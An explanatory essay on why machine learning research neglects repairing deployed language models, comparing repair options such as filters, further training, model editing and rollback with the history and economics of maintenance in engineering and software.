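# Why machine learning research underinvests in repairing deployed models

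## What it means to repair a deployed model

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by training, called weights, rather than on instructions written by a programmer. A large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, has billions of weights. A model is deployed once people outside its development team are using it, through a service or from downloaded weights. When use reveals faults, the developer can repair the model, restrict it, or wait for the next one to replace it. A common complaint about machine learning research is that it rewards new models, methods and datasets and neglects the correction of models already in use. To judge that complaint, we need some idea of what repairing a model involves, which is less obvious than it is for a bridge or a payroll program.

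### How a model reaches its users

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next word across a vast collection of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Staff first train the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the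 answer, and their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour.

A candidate model then goes through test sets, conversations with in-house experts, safety checks and a trial on a small number of users. It can still change after release. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving another round of post-training that often merged many small changes. Eventually a newly trained model replaces the old one. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that there were one or two major releases a year, but that figure soon became outdated. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that had all been released within four months, six of them by OpenAI.

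### A fault with no line of code

When a conventional program prints a wrong number, a programmer can usually trace the error to a line, rewrite it and rerun the tests. Repairing a trained model is different. *Foundation Model Engineering* (Ran, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the training data and network design to source code, training to a compiler, and the finished weights to a compiled binary, the file that a computer runs and almost nobody reads. A developer who finds a fault can change the data and train the model further, or edit the weights directly. But no single weight holds a given fact. Each answer depends on a great many weights, most of which contribute to other answers too. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) adds that models are probabilistic, which is a further obstacle. The same question can get a right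 answer nine times and a wrong one the tenth, so confirming that a fault is gone takes repeated trials.

Experiments from November 2026 show that AI agents can now repair some damaged networks by editing their weights directly. Faro and colleagues had an AI agent plant two or three faults in each of 42 small networks, of up to 230 million weights, by moving, reordering or changing the sign of at most 3% of the weights. Other agents then had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to restore its performance, without retraining it or being told that it had been altered. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most recovered between 10% and 38%. The agents usually located the faults, but many then failed to repair them because they undid a correct edit when the score did not change immediately.

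Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights a copy of itself in which noise had overwritten eight rows of one matrix. The model's repair raised the copy's score on unseen mathematics problems from 0% to 33%, compared with a little under 60% for the undamaged original. Repairs by versions with 4 and 9 billion weights left the score at zero.

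The networks in both experiments had worked before they were damaged, so there was a correct state to restore, unlike in a model that learned something false from its training data. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that an edit that raises the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, may come from search rather than understanding. Someone who only wants to fix the fault could accept such an edit, provided the tests also cover whatever else it affected.

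### One wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller a six-year-old may take in a day, and the chatbot gives the adult limit. A pharmacist reports the error, and the developer reproduces it.

The fastest remedy is a system-level fix, in which the developer leaves the weights alone and changes a filter, an instruction, a tool or an access rule around the model. The developer could add a line to the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before every conversation, telling the model to look up children's doses in a medical database. A filter could block any reply that mentions both a child and a quantity. Either change can take effect within hours. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt the same day it concluded that an update had gone wrong. But the filter will also block correct doses, and it may fail when a parent asks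 in Portuguese. The error also stays in the weights, so a customer who reaches the model without passing through the filter still gets the adult limit.

Arif and colleagues propose a patch that falls between an instruction and a retrained model. It is a short prefix of learned numbers, 50 "virtual tokens" long, placed before the user's input. Developers train only the prefix, first to imitate a safer reference model's answers and then to prefer those answers over the faulty model's own. The patch adds 0.003% to the roughly seven billion weights of Llama-2-7B, so a vendor could send it to customers as a small file. The tests covered toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. It is unclear whether a prefix can correct a dose, and the method requires another model that already gets the dose right.

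Further training changes the weights themselves. The developer collects questions about children's medicines with correct answers and continues training the model on them. The training might take days, and the checks longer. It can also damage almost anything else the model does. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) warned in *Tutorial*, an overview of reliability in machine learning, that a model may forget what it had learned when it is updated. Engineers call it a regression when something that worked before a change fails after it. For example, the chatbot might now give the right dose for children but refuse to discuss doses for adults. Customers may also have trained their own variants from the old weights, and Ran and colleagues point out that each variant then needs its own update.

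In model editing, the developer looks for the weights that most affect this one answer and changes only those, which takes minutes or hours of computing. Researchers disagree about how well such edits hold up under realistic testing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls for tests that look for "ripple effects". For example, if an edit changes the daily limit but not the dose per kilogram, the chatbot contradicts itself. Editing also assumes that the model has stored a wrong fact. The model may instead have the right figure for children but fail to register that the patient is six. In that case there is no fact to edit, and the model can fail the same way with every other drug.

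Unlearning, which removes knowledge a model has acquired, fits this case badly. It suits private data or instructions for making weapons, where the goal is for the model to give no answer. Here it would remove the wrong figure without supplying the right one, and it would take days of work, comparable to further training. Reuel and colleagues warn that unlearning may also remove harmless related concepts, and that a concept removed in English may survive in other languages.

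Rollback returns users to an earlier version of the model. One rollback took OpenAI about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable. Rollback helps only if the earlier version gave the right dose, and it discards every improvement made since. Restricting access works as quickly as a filter. The developer could reserve medical questions for verified clinicians, but parents would then look elsewhere, perhaps somewhere worse. Withdrawal takes the model offline within hours, which stops the fault but also ends the translation, programming help and everything else people used the model for. Replacement takes weeks or months, and the new model may have learned the same mistake from the same text and will have faults of its own. If the old model was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its weights, the copies will keep giving the adult limit for as long as people run them.

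A repair is a change that removes a known fault from a deployed model, or from the system around it, while keeping the rest working. A filter, further training or an edit qualifies if it does this. Withdrawing the model does not qualify, because nothing keeps working. Replacing the faulty model with a newly trained one is a separate category. Rollback and restricted access are borderline, because each takes away something users had.

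### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a catalogue of what a developer can do about a dangerous model that is already in use, borrowing from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. Reuel and colleagues summarise its five categories:

- user-based restrictions, such as leaving the chatbot open to hospitals alone;
- access frequency limits, such as a cap on questions per hour, which would slow the spread of wrong doses without correcting any;
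- capability or feature restrictions, which include output filters and attempts to train a capability away;
- use case restrictions, such as terms of service that forbid medical use;
- model shutdown, which runs from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

Little of the catalogue is repair, since only two of its 20 options produce new weights: removing a dangerous capability and training a narrower version of the model. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which deals with the cause. They write that remediation may take considerable experimentation and testing, both to confirm the fix and to make sure that it has caused no new problems. The catalogue is intended for catastrophes with deaths in the millions, and for models that a developer keeps behind an interface. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions "largely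 unenforceable" for open-weight models.

They also expect developers to hesitate to shut a model down, because a shutdown can break the products customers have built on it, drive those customers to a competitor and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Reuel and colleagues add that even a good repair conflicts with the stability users want, and that researchers who need to reproduce an old result want the old model, faults included. A hospital that had spent months validating the chatbot might also prefer to keep the old version, even if the new one only corrected a single dose.

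### Corrective, adaptive and perfective work

Repair is the corrective part of maintenance, which in the broad sense is all the work that keeps a technology usable after its introduction. SWEBOK's *Chapter 5*, from a reference guide to the software engineering profession, divides maintenance into corrective, adaptive and perfective types. The definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), the final draft of an international standard, apply fairly well to the chatbot. Corrective maintenance deals with discovered problems, such as the adult limit given for a child. Adaptive maintenance keeps a product usable when its surroundings change, as when a regulator lowers the recommended dose and an answer that was right last year is now wrong. Perfective maintenance improves a product that already works, for instance by making its dosage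 answers easier to read. The standard adds preventive maintenance, which deals with faults before they cause problems, and additive maintenance, which introduces new functions.

Adding a filter in a hurry is what the standard calls emergency maintenance, which keeps a system running temporarily, "pending corrective maintenance". *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (2024) applies the same idea to models that write programs, and defines a hotfix as a small, quick and temporary improvement aimed at one specific issue. Since both kinds of fix are meant to be temporary, a developer who adds a filter and never returns to the weights has done only the emergency maintenance.

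It is hard to measure how much maintenance work is corrective, even for ordinary software. A much-quoted survey of 69 maintenance managers, published in 1978, put the figure at 17.4% of maintenance effort. In *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003) instead classified changes to three products: a commercial real-time program, the core of the Linux operating system and the GCC compilers. Corrective changes made up 53.4% or 56.7% of the total, depending on the unit of counting. The managers had estimated time, whereas Schach and colleagues counted changes, but that difference probably does not explain the gap, since earlier work had found that a correction takes about 1.8 times the effort of a perfective change of similar size. Only about half of the managers had said their answers were based on reasonably accurate data. Changes to models are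 even harder to classify, because one round of further training can correct a dose, add a new guideline and improve the tone at the same time.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who complain that repair is neglected tend to conflate three claims: that researchers publish little on repair, that those who do it get little credit, and that people underinvest in it, meaning they do less of it than would be worthwhile.

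Testing the publication claim requires a count of repair papers, a rule for what counts as repair, and a total to compare the count with. The survey of managers and the count of code changes gave figures that differed threefold for the same sort of work, so the rule deserves as much scrutiny as the result. Remarks by specialists are weaker evidence. Saria and Subbaswamy called model maintenance "a largely open area" in 2019, but that was one informed impression from before ChatGPT.

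To show that repairing models earns researchers little credit, a study would have to compare citations, conference acceptance, hiring, promotion or pay between repair work and new work of similar quality. A shortage of repair papers would not be enough evidence, since researchers may avoid repair because it is difficult or because companies hold the weights they would need.

Underinvestment is the hardest to show because it means less effort than the benefits to everyone affected would justify. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose, and this fault will do $100,000 of harm before the chatbot is retired. A repair costs $40,000, including its side effects, and the developer expects to bear only $20,000 of the harm. The repair is worthwhile for everyone taken together, but the developer has no financial reason to make it. Now suppose the chatbot will be retired in two weeks and the remaining harm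 comes to $10,000. Leaving the fault alone then costs less than repairing it. Evidence for underinvestment has to cover the harm from unrepaired faults, the cost and side effects of repairing them, and what replacing the model would have achieved anyway.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A company may repair its models every week and publish nothing about it. Repair could also be well paid and respected, and there could still be too little of it if most of the harm from unrepaired models falls on people outside the company. Ran and colleagues write that the development of foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses) often halts after release, but they don't give a count. The same paper reports that OpenAI's models received an update every two weeks on average. Both statements may be true if the first describes models that people download and the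 second describes models that a company hosts. A figure for one kind is weak evidence about the other.

Correcting a published paper is different from repairing a model. If the chatbot's developers had also reported a false accuracy figure for medical questions, they would need an erratum to correct the figure and a separate repair to stop the chatbot from giving the wrong dose for the child. Authors and editors handle errata, and their work ends when the notice is published. Whoever controls the weights or the service has to make the repair, which can fail or break something else even after everyone agrees on what the error was. Evidence on how seldom journals correct papers therefore applies to deployed models only by analogy.

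## Historical and sociological studies of the low status of maintenance

Long before language models existed, historians and sociologists were asking why people who keep technology working get less credit than people who invent it. Most of their evidence is about credit, and less of it addresses whether societies do too little maintenance. Some of their figures show very heavy spending on maintenance despite its low status.

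### Technology in use

Much of this scholarship starts from *The Shock of the Old*, David Edgerton's global history of technology since 1900 (2008). Historians of technology had tended to follow a device from its invention to its first users and then move on to the next invention. Edgerton looked at what people were using, much of which was old. In a 2016 essay that The GovLab reposted, the historians Andrew Russell and Lee Vinsel cite two of his examples, the electric fan and many parts of the car, which have hardly changed. A history of inventions covers only the beginning of such an object's life and leaves out the cleaning, oiling and mending that come later.

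Edgerton also thinks that people overrate the new. He disputes some analysts' claim that a new kind of entrepreneurial university was creating whole industries. He points out that US universities and hospitals were earning about $1 billion a year from licences at the start of the twenty-first century. Even the largest recipients got no more than tens of millions, and most of the money came from a very few medical patents.

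In *Rethinking Repair* (2014), Steven Jackson argues that scholars should begin with breakdown because most writing about technology covers only design and production. One of his examples is the scrapping of old ships. Pictures of great ships nearly always show them being launched or in battle, but by some estimates, 80% of the world's commercial ocean fleet ends up on beaches in Bangladesh and India. Workers there take a freighter apart with blowtorches in a matter of weeks, and the scrap supplies 80% of Bangladesh's domestic steel industry.

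Jackson also draws on the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, who wrote in 1999 about "articulation work", the many small and often invisible adjustments that keep the parts of a system fitting together. For the chatbot that gave a child the adult dose, this might include noticing that a pharmacist and a parent have complained about the same fault, or warning a hospital that a new filter will block some of its own queries. Job titles don't mention this work, and people notice it mainly when it stops. Jackson offers a way of looking at technology, backed by examples that don't measure how much repair goes unnoticed. Nobody knows the amount, and Jackson gives one reason: repair leaves few of the documents and statistics that production does.

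### Prizes and textbooks

Russell and Vinsel, in *Make Maintainers*, look for evidence of maintenance's low status in how engineers honour and train one another. They distinguish innovation from "innovation-speak", talk that treats innovation as valuable in itself and as a cure for most problems. They trace innovation-speak to economics. In the late 1950s and 1960s, economists such as Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow proposed that technological change contributed significantly to growth. By the late 1970s, governments were adopting policies to produce more technological change. In 1980, the US Bayh-Dole Act let researchers patent inventions made with federal money, and universities began to measure themselves by patents and grants.

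Engineering's top prizes also tend to reward invention. The criteria for the Medal of Honor, the highest award of the electrical engineers' body IEEE, include originality, publications and patents, which someone who had kept a power grid running for 30 years would struggle to meet. Russell and Vinsel report that recent winners were mostly inventors. The Draper Prize, the highest award of the US National Academy of Engineering, also typically rewards new inventions. Russell and Vinsel do not count the winners, so it is hard to say how rare the exceptions are.

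Engineering degrees commonly end with a project in which students build something new, such as a robot or a drone, although most engineers do no design once they have a job. Russell and Vinsel say that over 70% of engineers maintain or oversee existing systems. They also find that nine of the 13 case studies in a 2006 engineering ethics textbook deal wholly or mostly with research, design and development. This is only one textbook, and they otherwise praise it.

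Russell and Vinsel also cite weaker evidence, a survey in which the engineer Angela Bielefeldt asked 64 engineering students which of five ethical frameworks was closest to their own outlook. The largest group, 18 students, chose the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. Russell and Vinsel regard maintenance as a form of care and conclude that the usual curriculum suits students badly. But the other 46 students chose something else, and a student can value care without wanting to maintain anything.

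The prizes are reasonable evidence that the engineering profession reserves its highest honours for people who create new technology, but Russell and Vinsel do not compare the pay or promotion of maintainers and designers.

### Software that cannot wear out

Ordinary software is probably the closest historical parallel to a trained model, since neither has parts that wear out. Even so, Ensmenger (2008), in *Fixing things that can never be broken*, reports that maintenance has taken between 50% and 70% of all spending on software since the early 1960s. In 1972 the industry analyst Richard Canning warned that this was only the tip of a "maintenance iceberg".

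Some maintenance removes mistakes that were there from the start. Maurice Wilkes, one of the first people to program a modern computer, recalled realising in June 1949 that finding errors in programs would take up much of the rest of his life. But Ensmenger treats such fixes as a small part of the total, citing a study from the early 1980s that put emergency fixes at no more than a fifth of maintenance work. Most of the rest is enhancement, and much of that is what Canning called responses to changes in the business environment. For example, a payroll program that calculates exactly what its designers intended becomes wrong, without anyone changing it, if the government changes the tax rules or the company buys a rival with a different pension scheme.

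Ensmenger argues that software must be continually adapted because it is only one part of a system whose machines, people and procedures keep changing. By the end of the 1960s, computing specialists were using "software" to mean documentation, training and consulting as well as code. Adaptation so dominated maintenance work that some observers wanted to replace the term "maintenance" with "software evolution" or "continuation engineering".

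Maintenance's share of budgets is better established than the split between fixes and other maintenance work. Ensmenger's sources include the 1978 survey of maintenance managers, whose data are uncertain, but Canning's estimate that maintenance took between half and two-thirds of programming resources dates from 1972 and so did not depend on that survey. The claim that fixes are a small part of maintenance is less certain, because Schach and colleagues counted a much higher share of corrections.

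Programmers had several reasons to avoid maintenance. They had to change live systems, where a mistake did immediate damage. The work involved little design, so colleagues thought it boring. Most programs came with poor documentation or none, and the maintainer had to work out what someone else had meant. Many programmers preferred to start from scratch, but an organisation could seldom allow that because so many of its procedures had been built around the old program, so old code stayed in use. According to a 2008 article that Ensmenger cites, 90% of the world's financial transactions still ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that critics derided as backward even then.

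Ensmenger gives no figures on who did maintenance work, so it is unclear whether it went to junior programmers because senior ones could refuse it. Leaving it to beginners would also have been a considerable risk for a firm, because finding one's way around an undocumented system while customers are using it takes experience.

Software maintenance was unpopular but took up most of software budgets, because companies needed systems such as payroll to keep running. Its low status did not prevent this spending, though it may have affected who did the work and how well they did it.

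### What Canada counted

Economic records rarely show maintenance separately, which has made it hard for economists to measure and may also help explain its low status. Albonico, Kalyvitis and Pappa (2013), in *Capital Maintenance and Depreciation over the Business Cycle*, point out that a firm's own employees do most of its maintenance, so there is no sale for statisticians to record. When a firm hires an outside repairer, national accounts usually treat the bill as one more input to production, so nobody can separate the repair's contribution to measured output from that of other inputs.

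For its *Forecast of 1947 Investment By Canadian Business*, the Government of Canada asked some 12,000 firms to report planned repair spending separately from planned capital spending. Ellen McGrattan and James Schmitz used the Canadian survey data in *Maintenance and Repair* (1999) to criticise standard growth models, in which a firm makes no further decisions about a machine after buying it. They found that maintenance spending was large relative to investment and partly a substitute for it, since an owner can often repair an old machine instead of buying a new one.

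According to Albonico and colleagues, Canadian businesses and government spent an average of about 6.3% of GDP on maintenance and repair between 1956 and 1993. That was more than four times the 1.4% spent on research and development over the same period, and slightly less than the 6.8% spent on education.

Russell and Vinsel, citing page 79 of *The Shock of the Old*, give a much higher figure for Canada, between 11% and 21% of GDP, but don't say which years it covers. This range and the survey's 6.3% almost certainly measure different things. In the survey, maintenance came to roughly a third of spending on new investment, which puts new investment at about 19% of GDP. At the same ratio, maintenance of 11% to 21% of GDP would put new investment at 33% to 63%, which is implausible. The higher range may include other costs or be a share of something other than GDP. The 6.3% figure is safer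 to use because its survey, scope and period are all known.

American data suggest that official statistics can miss much of the maintenance that firms do. For 2007 to 2009, the US Census Bureau asked manufacturers about repair services but not about repairs by their own staff. The figures that Albonico and colleagues report imply that repair was about 1.8% of manufacturing output. In Canada, where the survey covered maintenance more fully, repair of equipment alone averaged 6% of manufacturing output between 1956 and 2005. The countries and years differ, so the omission of in-house labour may not explain the whole gap.

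### Why upkeep earns little credit

It is hard to take credit for maintenance because it succeeds when nothing happens. Places Journal's *Maintenance and Care* quotes the economist Larry Summers, who observed that nobody ever got recognised for a maintenance project, or much blamed for putting one off while still in office. The lack of blame may matter more than the lack of recognition. A mayor who skips bridge repairs saves money now, and the bridge fails during someone else's term. Deferred work also tends to pile up. Organisational researchers call the cycle in which breakdowns leave less and less time for upkeep a "capability trap".

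Accounting reinforces the low status of maintenance because a company has a research budget but spreads its maintenance costs across wages and supplies. A manager who wants to reward maintenance therefore has no figure to cite.

Credit is also easier to assign for an invention, which usually has a date and a credited inventor, than for upkeep, which is spread over many people and many years. Engineering prizes reflect this difference. It also affects politicians, who in Russell and Vinsel's example can cut the ribbon on a new bridge but have little opportunity to take credit for an old one that still stands.

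The low status of maintenance is also tied to the social standing of the people who do it. Places Journal connects maintenance with housework, which women did without pay, and with domestic service, in which poor women, immigrants and women of colour had long worked for wages. Jackson compares professors with the cleaners who work in the same buildings at night, and links the difference in visibility to the difference in pay. Work may lose standing because low-status people do it, or low-status people may get the work because others have turned it down, and these examples fit either explanation. Public esteem does not guarantee better treatment either. The librarian Fobazi Ettarh, whom Places Journal cites, argues that librarians learn to accept low pay and growing workloads because people regard their work as a calling.

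A fifth influence, the specificity of maintenance knowledge, gets less attention in this literature but seems important for research. MacIver (2020) notes in *From Maintaining to Making* that people maintain a specific car, not cars in general. Two identical cars gradually become different as their owners damage and modify them. Much of what a mechanic knows about one car may therefore be of no use to anyone else.

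### Prestigious repairs and inventive ones

Maintenance does not always have low status. Surgeons repair bodies, and few occupations have higher standing. Museums trust conservators with very valuable paintings. These exceptions fit the influences above fairly well. Surgical patients know that something was wrong and who fixed it, long training keeps most people out, and conservators gain some prestige from the paintings. The nurses who change dressings after surgery also do maintenance, but with less pay and fame. Perhaps the safest claim is that routine, anonymous upkeep has low status, while a visible rescue by a named expert often does not.

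Repair can also produce new things. Jackson cites the historian Janet Abbate's account of how the early internet grew as engineers hit the limits of existing protocols and found ways around them. In *The Persistence of Technology*, Weber and Krebs describe a body of research that treats repairs as incremental innovations, because repairers often alter the original. In a passage that MacIver quotes, Edgerton writes that many twentieth-century firms began by maintaining a technology, then manufactured it and then started to innovate, but adds that others never did. We do not know how common either path was.

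The status of repair is hard to measure because people may call a clever fix an innovation and credit it as one. The work still labeled maintenance is then dull almost by definition.

Some old technology should also be scrapped. Russell and Vinsel argue for a "maintenance habit" in IEEE's *Point/Counterpoint*, and the aerospace engineer Ella Atkins replies there that something innovative decades ago "may be better to replace than repair". Atkins gives no rule for deciding when, but the objection is valid. Evidence that people look down on repair does not show that more repair would be worthwhile.

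Much of the scholarship examines cases that researchers chose because repair mattered in them, such as shipbreaking and the New York subway. These cases reveal neglected work but do not show how typical it is. Many of the broader numbers also come from the same source. Russell and Vinsel's footnotes for the Canadian range and for the 70% of engineers both lead to *The Shock of the Old*, and the second also cites a book by the historian Svante Lindqvist. Writers in the field recognise the risk of partisanship. Jackson warns against nostalgia and heroism, and notes that repair helped to sustain Nazi Germany's war machine. The geographer Jessica Barnes, cited in Places Journal, similarly warns against romanticising repair.

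### From payrolls to language models

Low status could do more harm in a research field than it did in corporate computing, so the history of COBOL is only limited reassurance. A company that relies on a payroll program will pay somebody to maintain it, however tedious the job. Academic researchers have more freedom to choose their topics, and no payroll stops if none of them chooses repair.

The preference for named originators is the influence most likely to carry over to machine learning. Researchers build careers on work published under their own names, and people who use a model or dataset usually cite the paper that introduced it. Someone who later corrects the model is improving work credited to another team. But a researcher can also present a repair technique as an invention. If this account is right, we would expect the field to reward new methods for editing models more than correcting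 a particular model and checking a year later that the correction has held.

MacIver's point about specific cars probably applies to models too. Researchers may learn little about other chatbots from correcting one chatbot's dosage answers, and journals prefer general results. But unlike cars, all copies of a model start out identical and stay that way until someone changes them, so a single repair can serve millions of users. Once customers have trained their own variants, the copies diverge much as two old cars do.

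Incomplete accounts of repair work are more of a problem in companies than in universities. Company developers mix corrections with other changes in the same round of training, so outsiders cannot tell how much effort went into repair. In universities, a published paper on repair earns credit like any other paper. Maintaining a shared dataset or code library may earn none, and data work in machine learning also has low status.

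The tendency for successful maintenance to go unnoticed should be less of a problem for research on model repair than for bridges, because a researcher can report how often a model gives the wrong dose before and after a correction. Prevention is harder to show, since a fault that never reached users has no earlier error rate to compare against.

The association of maintenance with lower-status groups applies least well to machine learning, because the people who adjust a model's weights are mostly well-paid engineers, sometimes the same ones who built it. The association might hold for people who label training data or read flagged conversations, but the history of domestic service is weak evidence about either group.

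Sometimes lack of access prevents repair, and status has little to do with it. Discard Studies' *Beyond breakdown* (2017) contrasts settings where everyone may join in repairs with those that leave them to specialists, and notes that cars in richer countries now contain so much electronics that only well-equipped workshops can service them. Jackson describes a 2012 Apple laptop with its memory soldered in place and its battery glued to the case. A model that a company keeps behind an interface is even less accessible. Outside researchers cannot correct its weights, however much credit the work would bring.

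Edgerton's and Ensmenger's arguments both depend on technology lasting a long time. Roads and COBOL programs stay in use for decades, partly because replacing them would disrupt everything that depends on them, so maintaining them eventually takes more work than inventing them did. Language model developers may release a successor within months, and a customer can sometimes switch by changing one line of code. In such cases, a developer may leave a fault unrepaired because a replacement is coming, even if everyone at the company values repair highly.

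## Models of the incentive to replace instead of repair

Several theories predict that delays, credit and costs are enough to make organisations neglect maintenance, even where nobody looks down on it. They differ on which work is neglected. Some imply that organisations respond well enough to visible failures but do too little to prevent them. Repairing a deployed model has something in common with both responding to failures and preventing them.

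### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) tried to explain why firms give up on improvement programmes that work. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors, and built simulations of what they observed.

In their account, output depends on how long people work and on the capability of the process, meaning its usable output per hour. Training, planned maintenance and tracing defects to their causes all raise capability, but only after a delay of a few months for simple machinery and up to several years for product development. Capability also decays if nobody attends to it.

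Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and 8 on upkeep, which is just enough to stop capability from decaying. At 10 units an hour, it makes 320 units a week. The manager wants more, so the team drops the upkeep and spends all 40 hours on production. Output rises to 400. If capability then falls by 5% a month, output is down to about 326 after four months and 310 after five. The team now makes less than it did at the start and has no hours left to add. Restoring the eight hours of upkeep would immediately cut output to about 248 and would only halt the decline.

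Repenning and Sterman's simulations also show that cutting back on improvement work raises performance at first and lowers it later, while investing in improvement does the reverse. The decline then reinforces itself, because falling output puts people under more pressure to skip upkeep.

The delay also hides the cause. In one of their examples, a manager presses each worker for six more productive hours a week. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly cutting training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that the workers had been slacking, which overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. When capability declines months later, the manager blames slacking again. Meanwhile, the firm promotes people who rescue late projects, and those people tend to favour others like themselves.

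The best evidence that firms can escape comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants had 10% to 15% less uptime. A Du Pont team turned a simulation of the problem into a role-playing game, which some 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992. Maintenance costs fell by 20% on average at plants that adopted the programme, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. Repenning and Sterman do not say how plants came to adopt it, so better-run plants may have been more likely to do so.

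At a BP refinery in Ohio that used the same game, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months before the benefits arrived. One team there stopped the refinery from burning off butane, a problem that people on the team had known how to fix for eight years. The fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

The trap's prediction for AI developers is less clear. Adding a filter after each complaint is a lot like reworking defective parts, and companies do reward that. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*, a plainer account of the same research, explains that defects are easy to see and quick to fix, while the process problems that cause them are often invisible. For the chatbot that gave a child the adult dose of a painkiller, we would expect a quick system-level fix and too little work on why the model failed to register that the patient was six.

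The people who do the slower work may also get little of the benefit. The same article describes an electronics manufacturer that asked its engineers to record their designs in a shared library for later projects. By the company's estimate, the library and two related reforms achieved only 20% of their aims. An AI developer's staff face a similar choice when deciding whether to document the cause of a fault for whoever trains the next model.

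The trap also depends on improvements lasting long enough to save at least as much time as they took. Repenning and Sterman note that improvements have shorter lives in organisations whose products and people change quickly, as they do in AI companies. A correction to one model's weights may be discarded with that model, whereas a good set of test questions about children's doses will still be useful for the next. The trap is therefore a better argument for investing in tests, tools and training data than for correcting one model's weights.

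### Credit for coming first

Academic researchers face a different incentive, the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or none to someone who makes it a month later. The sociologist Robert Merton analysed the rule in 1957, drawing on priority disputes that went back centuries. The philosopher Michael Strevens later defended it on the grounds that making the same discovery again adds little to what society gains from the first.

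This defence works less well for repair. Suppose one team publishes a way to correct a chatbot's doses for children, and another team uses it to correct a second company's chatbot. The second correction may protect as many children as the first, but it earns much less credit because the method is no longer new. If somebody checks a year later and finds that both corrections have failed, that check could be worth more than either correction, but it would earn little credit because it came third.

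The priority rule also discourages slow testing. A team that spends six months looking for side effects risks losing the credit to a rival that spends one month. But the rule does not predict a shortage of papers on repair, since a new repair method also counts as a discovery. It also has much less influence on a company's engineers, who get paid whether or not they are first.

### Disaster relief and disaster prevention

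Elections provide unusually good data on whether people reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with spending in the three years before an election, controlling for disaster damage, the party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings.

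Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7 figure. They also caution that these are average returns, and that the next dollar would probably prevent less damage because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. Even so, the estimates favour more preparedness.

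Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, and neither did the largest projects. These results do not fit well with the obvious explanation, that the benefits of prevention arrive after the politician has left office. The form of the spending mattered more, since relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so we can't tell whether voters would reward prevention that they received personally.

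In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their national surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and favoured hypothetical candidates who offered it. Ballot measures to fund prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures. They suggest that voters may hear less about prevention than about relief, because relief follows an event already in the news. Both sets of findings could be right, since people can value something and still fail to reward it when they don't know it has happened.

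Repairing a chatbot falls between disaster relief and disaster prevention. A repair follows a known failure, so it should be visible, but most of the people who benefit never learn that they did. A parent who gets the right dose from a chatbot today does not know that it gave the wrong one last month. If Gilens and colleagues are right about the effect of information, developers might earn more credit by telling users what they have repaired. The comparison with voters is limited because many of an AI company's customers are businesses that can test a model themselves, while voters cannot test a levee.

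### The case for waiting

Leaving a faulty model unrepaired may still be sensible if it will soon be retired. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Summarizing work at the research group Epoch AI, they report that this cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

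The rate at which prices fall varies with the test and the method. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and that the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. At any of these rates, customers soon have a strong financial reason to leave an old model.

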